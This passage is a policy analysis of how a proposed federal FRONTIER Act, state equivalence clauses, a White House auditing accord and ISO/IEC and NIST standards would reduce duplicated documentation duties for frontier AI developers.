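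The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets of the preemption clause. The clause itself is less clear, because it forbids a state to "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers in the covered areas. A state could argue that obligations already in its law are not new. The word "enforce" and the sponsors' summary both weigh against that reading, but the ambiguity could lead to a lawsuit.

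AB 2013 would probably survive, because the clause covers disclosures about training only where they relate to catastrophic risk. State whistleblower protections would probably survive too, since the clause covers what developers disclose, not how they treat their staff.

The clause would affect only part of Newsom's plan. It clearly covers mandatory outside oversight of catastrophic risk, but it may not cover baseline safety standards or a state shutdown power, because it applies to disclosure, auditing and incident reporting. The bill makes the Secretary's emergency orders the only way for federal officials to stop a model on these grounds, but does not mention state officials there. The bill is meant to prevent a patchwork of documents, but it could still let safety standards vary by state, which would be much harder for companies to manage.

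Developers would have a year after enactment to publish their first federal frameworks, but the preemption clause has no delayed start. If the clause took effect immediately, developers might have no enforceable duty in any state to have a framework for up to a year.

### What one federal law would save developer A

Developer A's 19 documents include 11 for the three states. A would need only five documents in the United States if the FRONTIER Act passed, A's AI spending made it a large developer, and courts read the preemption clause as the sponsors do. Those five would be a framework, a transparency report, a summary of internal-use risks, a disclosure statement and the training-data summary for California. A's worldwide total would fall from 19 to 13.

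A would write almost as much as before, because five of the six documents it would no longer need were copies of others, and the sixth was a disclosure statement with a different list of offices. It would save more on administration, because it would deal with one federal office instead of three state agencies, and in later years it would need to satisfy only one law on audits. It would also be protected from states adding requirements, which may matter more to A than the rest of the clause.

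Some companies would have more to do under the federal bill. A developer with $400 million in annual revenue avoids the heavier state duties, but would count as large under the bill if it had spent $1 billion on AI in the past three years. Developers B and C would have no less to do, because their models are too small for any of these laws and their documentation duties come from the EU and AB 2013.

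### The bill's prospects

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the bill after its introduction and referral to two House committees on 23 July. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

Members of the next Congress have shown interest in heavier regulation, but they would have to get it past a president who prefers lighter regulation. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, hopes this disagreement will produce a modest compromise, though it could just as easily produce no law. Preemption is likely to remain part of any deal. When Senator Maria Cantwell proposed her own frontier framework, Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argued that a federal law could help consumers and industry only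 if it replaced the state rules.

Another House bill, H.R. 8094, would reduce duplicated work without requiring one uniform document. The text on GovInfo would let a company comply with some or all of the bill by publishing the required information in a larger document, such as a model card. California already accepts model cards in this way.

### How the equivalence clauses work

The three states have prepared for a federal law with equivalence clauses, which let a company comply with a federal rule instead of a state one. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes the procedure, which is much the same in each state. These clauses could apply if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act's reporting duties without its preemption clause.

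1. California's designated agency would compare the federal rule on incidents with the state's. It could recognise the federal rule if it was substantially equivalent or stricter. A 72-hour deadline is stricter than California's 15 days, and the federal definition of an incident covers more thefts.
2. Developer A would choose whether to use the federal rule. If it did, it would file a declaration with the state.
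3. A would report incidents under the federal rule, and California would treat it as complying with the state's.
4. If A missed the federal deadline, it would also be breaking California law.

The last step matters most because the state gives up its own procedure but keeps the power to punish a company that fails to report. Under preemption, the state would have only the powers Congress left it.

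California's and New York's clauses apply only to incident reports, while Illinois's also covers safety frameworks and audits. The broader coverage makes practical sense because Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an audit. Without it, a federal audit requirement could leave a company paying two auditors to check the same framework.

These clauses have not yet saved anyone any work, because Congress has not passed a comparable law. They also give a lot of discretion to state officials, who could decide that a federal rule is not strict enough. Morrison Foerster suggests that the clauses also help states protect their own laws. Courts sometimes find that a federal law displaces state law even when Congress did not say so, for instance because the two conflict, and a state that accepts the federal rule gives a court less reason to do this.

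The clauses refer only to federal rules, though they could have covered other rules too. A company therefore cannot use its EU Model Report to satisfy Illinois, even where the report contains more than Illinois requires. California and New York could also easily have recognised each other's frameworks, but did not. A company can still use the same text in both states, but only while their requirements stay alike.

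### The White House accord

While Congress debated, the administration went back to voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of every kind, as Arnold & Porter explain in *What's In A Name?* (2026), so the accord applies to today's models as well as future ones.

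Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls, the checks a company uses to make sure its staff follow its rules, are due by 31 January 2027.

These deadlines come a year before the first audits under Illinois law. If the federal standards cover the same topics as the Illinois audit, companies could use the same auditor and much of the same evidence for both. Illinois might also recognise the federal standards under its equivalence clause, which can apply to federal guidance as well as legislation. The federal government would have to publish them in a suitable form, and Illinois would have to find them strict enough.

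The accord cannot remove any state duty by itself, and it is easier to abandon than a law, as the fate of earlier pledges suggests. Its main value for documentation may be that auditors will gain a year's experience examining frontier developers and lawmakers will learn whether enough qualified auditors exist.

### Technical standards for models and datasets

When a law requires developers to describe their training data, a technical standard can define the fields, units and methods that make their descriptions comparable. A joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) does the main international work on such standards.

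The best-known ISO/IEC standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001 from 2023, is a management standard that sets out how an organisation should assign responsibility for AI, assess risks and keep records. An outside body can certify that the organisation does so, but two certified companies may still record different facts about their models. ISO/IEC 12792, published in 2025, is closer to what readers of documentation need because it provides a common vocabulary for the information that different people might want about an AI system. The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers the quality of data used for machine learning, including ways to measure and report it.

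In 2025 NIST began a pilot project on "zero drafts", in which it collects public comments, writes an early version of a standard and passes it to a standards body. The body can change the draft and must still reach consensus on it. NIST aims to shorten the slowest part of the process, when a committee starts without a draft. In September 2025 it published an extended outline for a standard on documenting AI datasets and models, which is still several steps away from a standard that a regulator could cite.

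Howell and Ifayemi's experts favoured an international standard in 2024, and it remains the only remedy that could work on both sides of the Atlantic. SB 53 already requires large developers to explain how they use national and international standards, so they could add a good one to their frameworks without a new law. This would be harder in Europe, because European bodies would first have to adapt the standard to the AI Act's definitions.

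Standards also work better for some subjects than others. Experts could agree fairly quickly on how to count tokens or report energy use, but they are much less likely to agree on how to measure whether a model would deceive its developers, because researchers are still arguing about the tests.

### Which remedy would remove which difference

| Difference | Most suitable remedy | What it depends on |
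|---|---|---|
| Separate state filings and a possible second audit | Preemption; in Illinois, equivalence could also work | Congress passing a law with real duties |
| Incident deadlines of 15 days and 72 hours | Preemption or equivalence | A federal reporting rule |
| Training-data headings in California and the EU | A technical standard | Both governments accepting the same format |
| Reports that each developer organises in its own way | A technical standard, or a format set by federal officials | Enough detail to make answers comparable |
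| Contents of American and EU safety frameworks | A technical standard, for test methods only | Scientific agreement on the tests |
| Thresholds and definitions of severe risk | Agreement between governments | Lawmakers changing their own statutes |
| Chinese tests and filings | None of these | Negotiations with China |

The FRONTIER Act would remove the differences between American states most quickly, if Congress kept the bill's duties as well as its preemption clause. Equivalence clauses would achieve less but would let states enforce their own laws and respond to new dangers. They are the better choice while the three laws remain so similar, because preemption would save developers little documentation work and would stop states from correcting a federal mistake. If California adopts Newsom's plan and other states write different standards, the case for a single federal rule will be much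 stronger.

None of the American proposals would do much to reduce the larger differences between US and EU requirements. Developer A would still need a separate Model Report, a broader risk assessment and full documentation for the AI Office. Most of the political effort has gone into merging three state laws that a company can already satisfy with nearly the same documents. Standards that might bring American and European documentation closer together have received far less attention.
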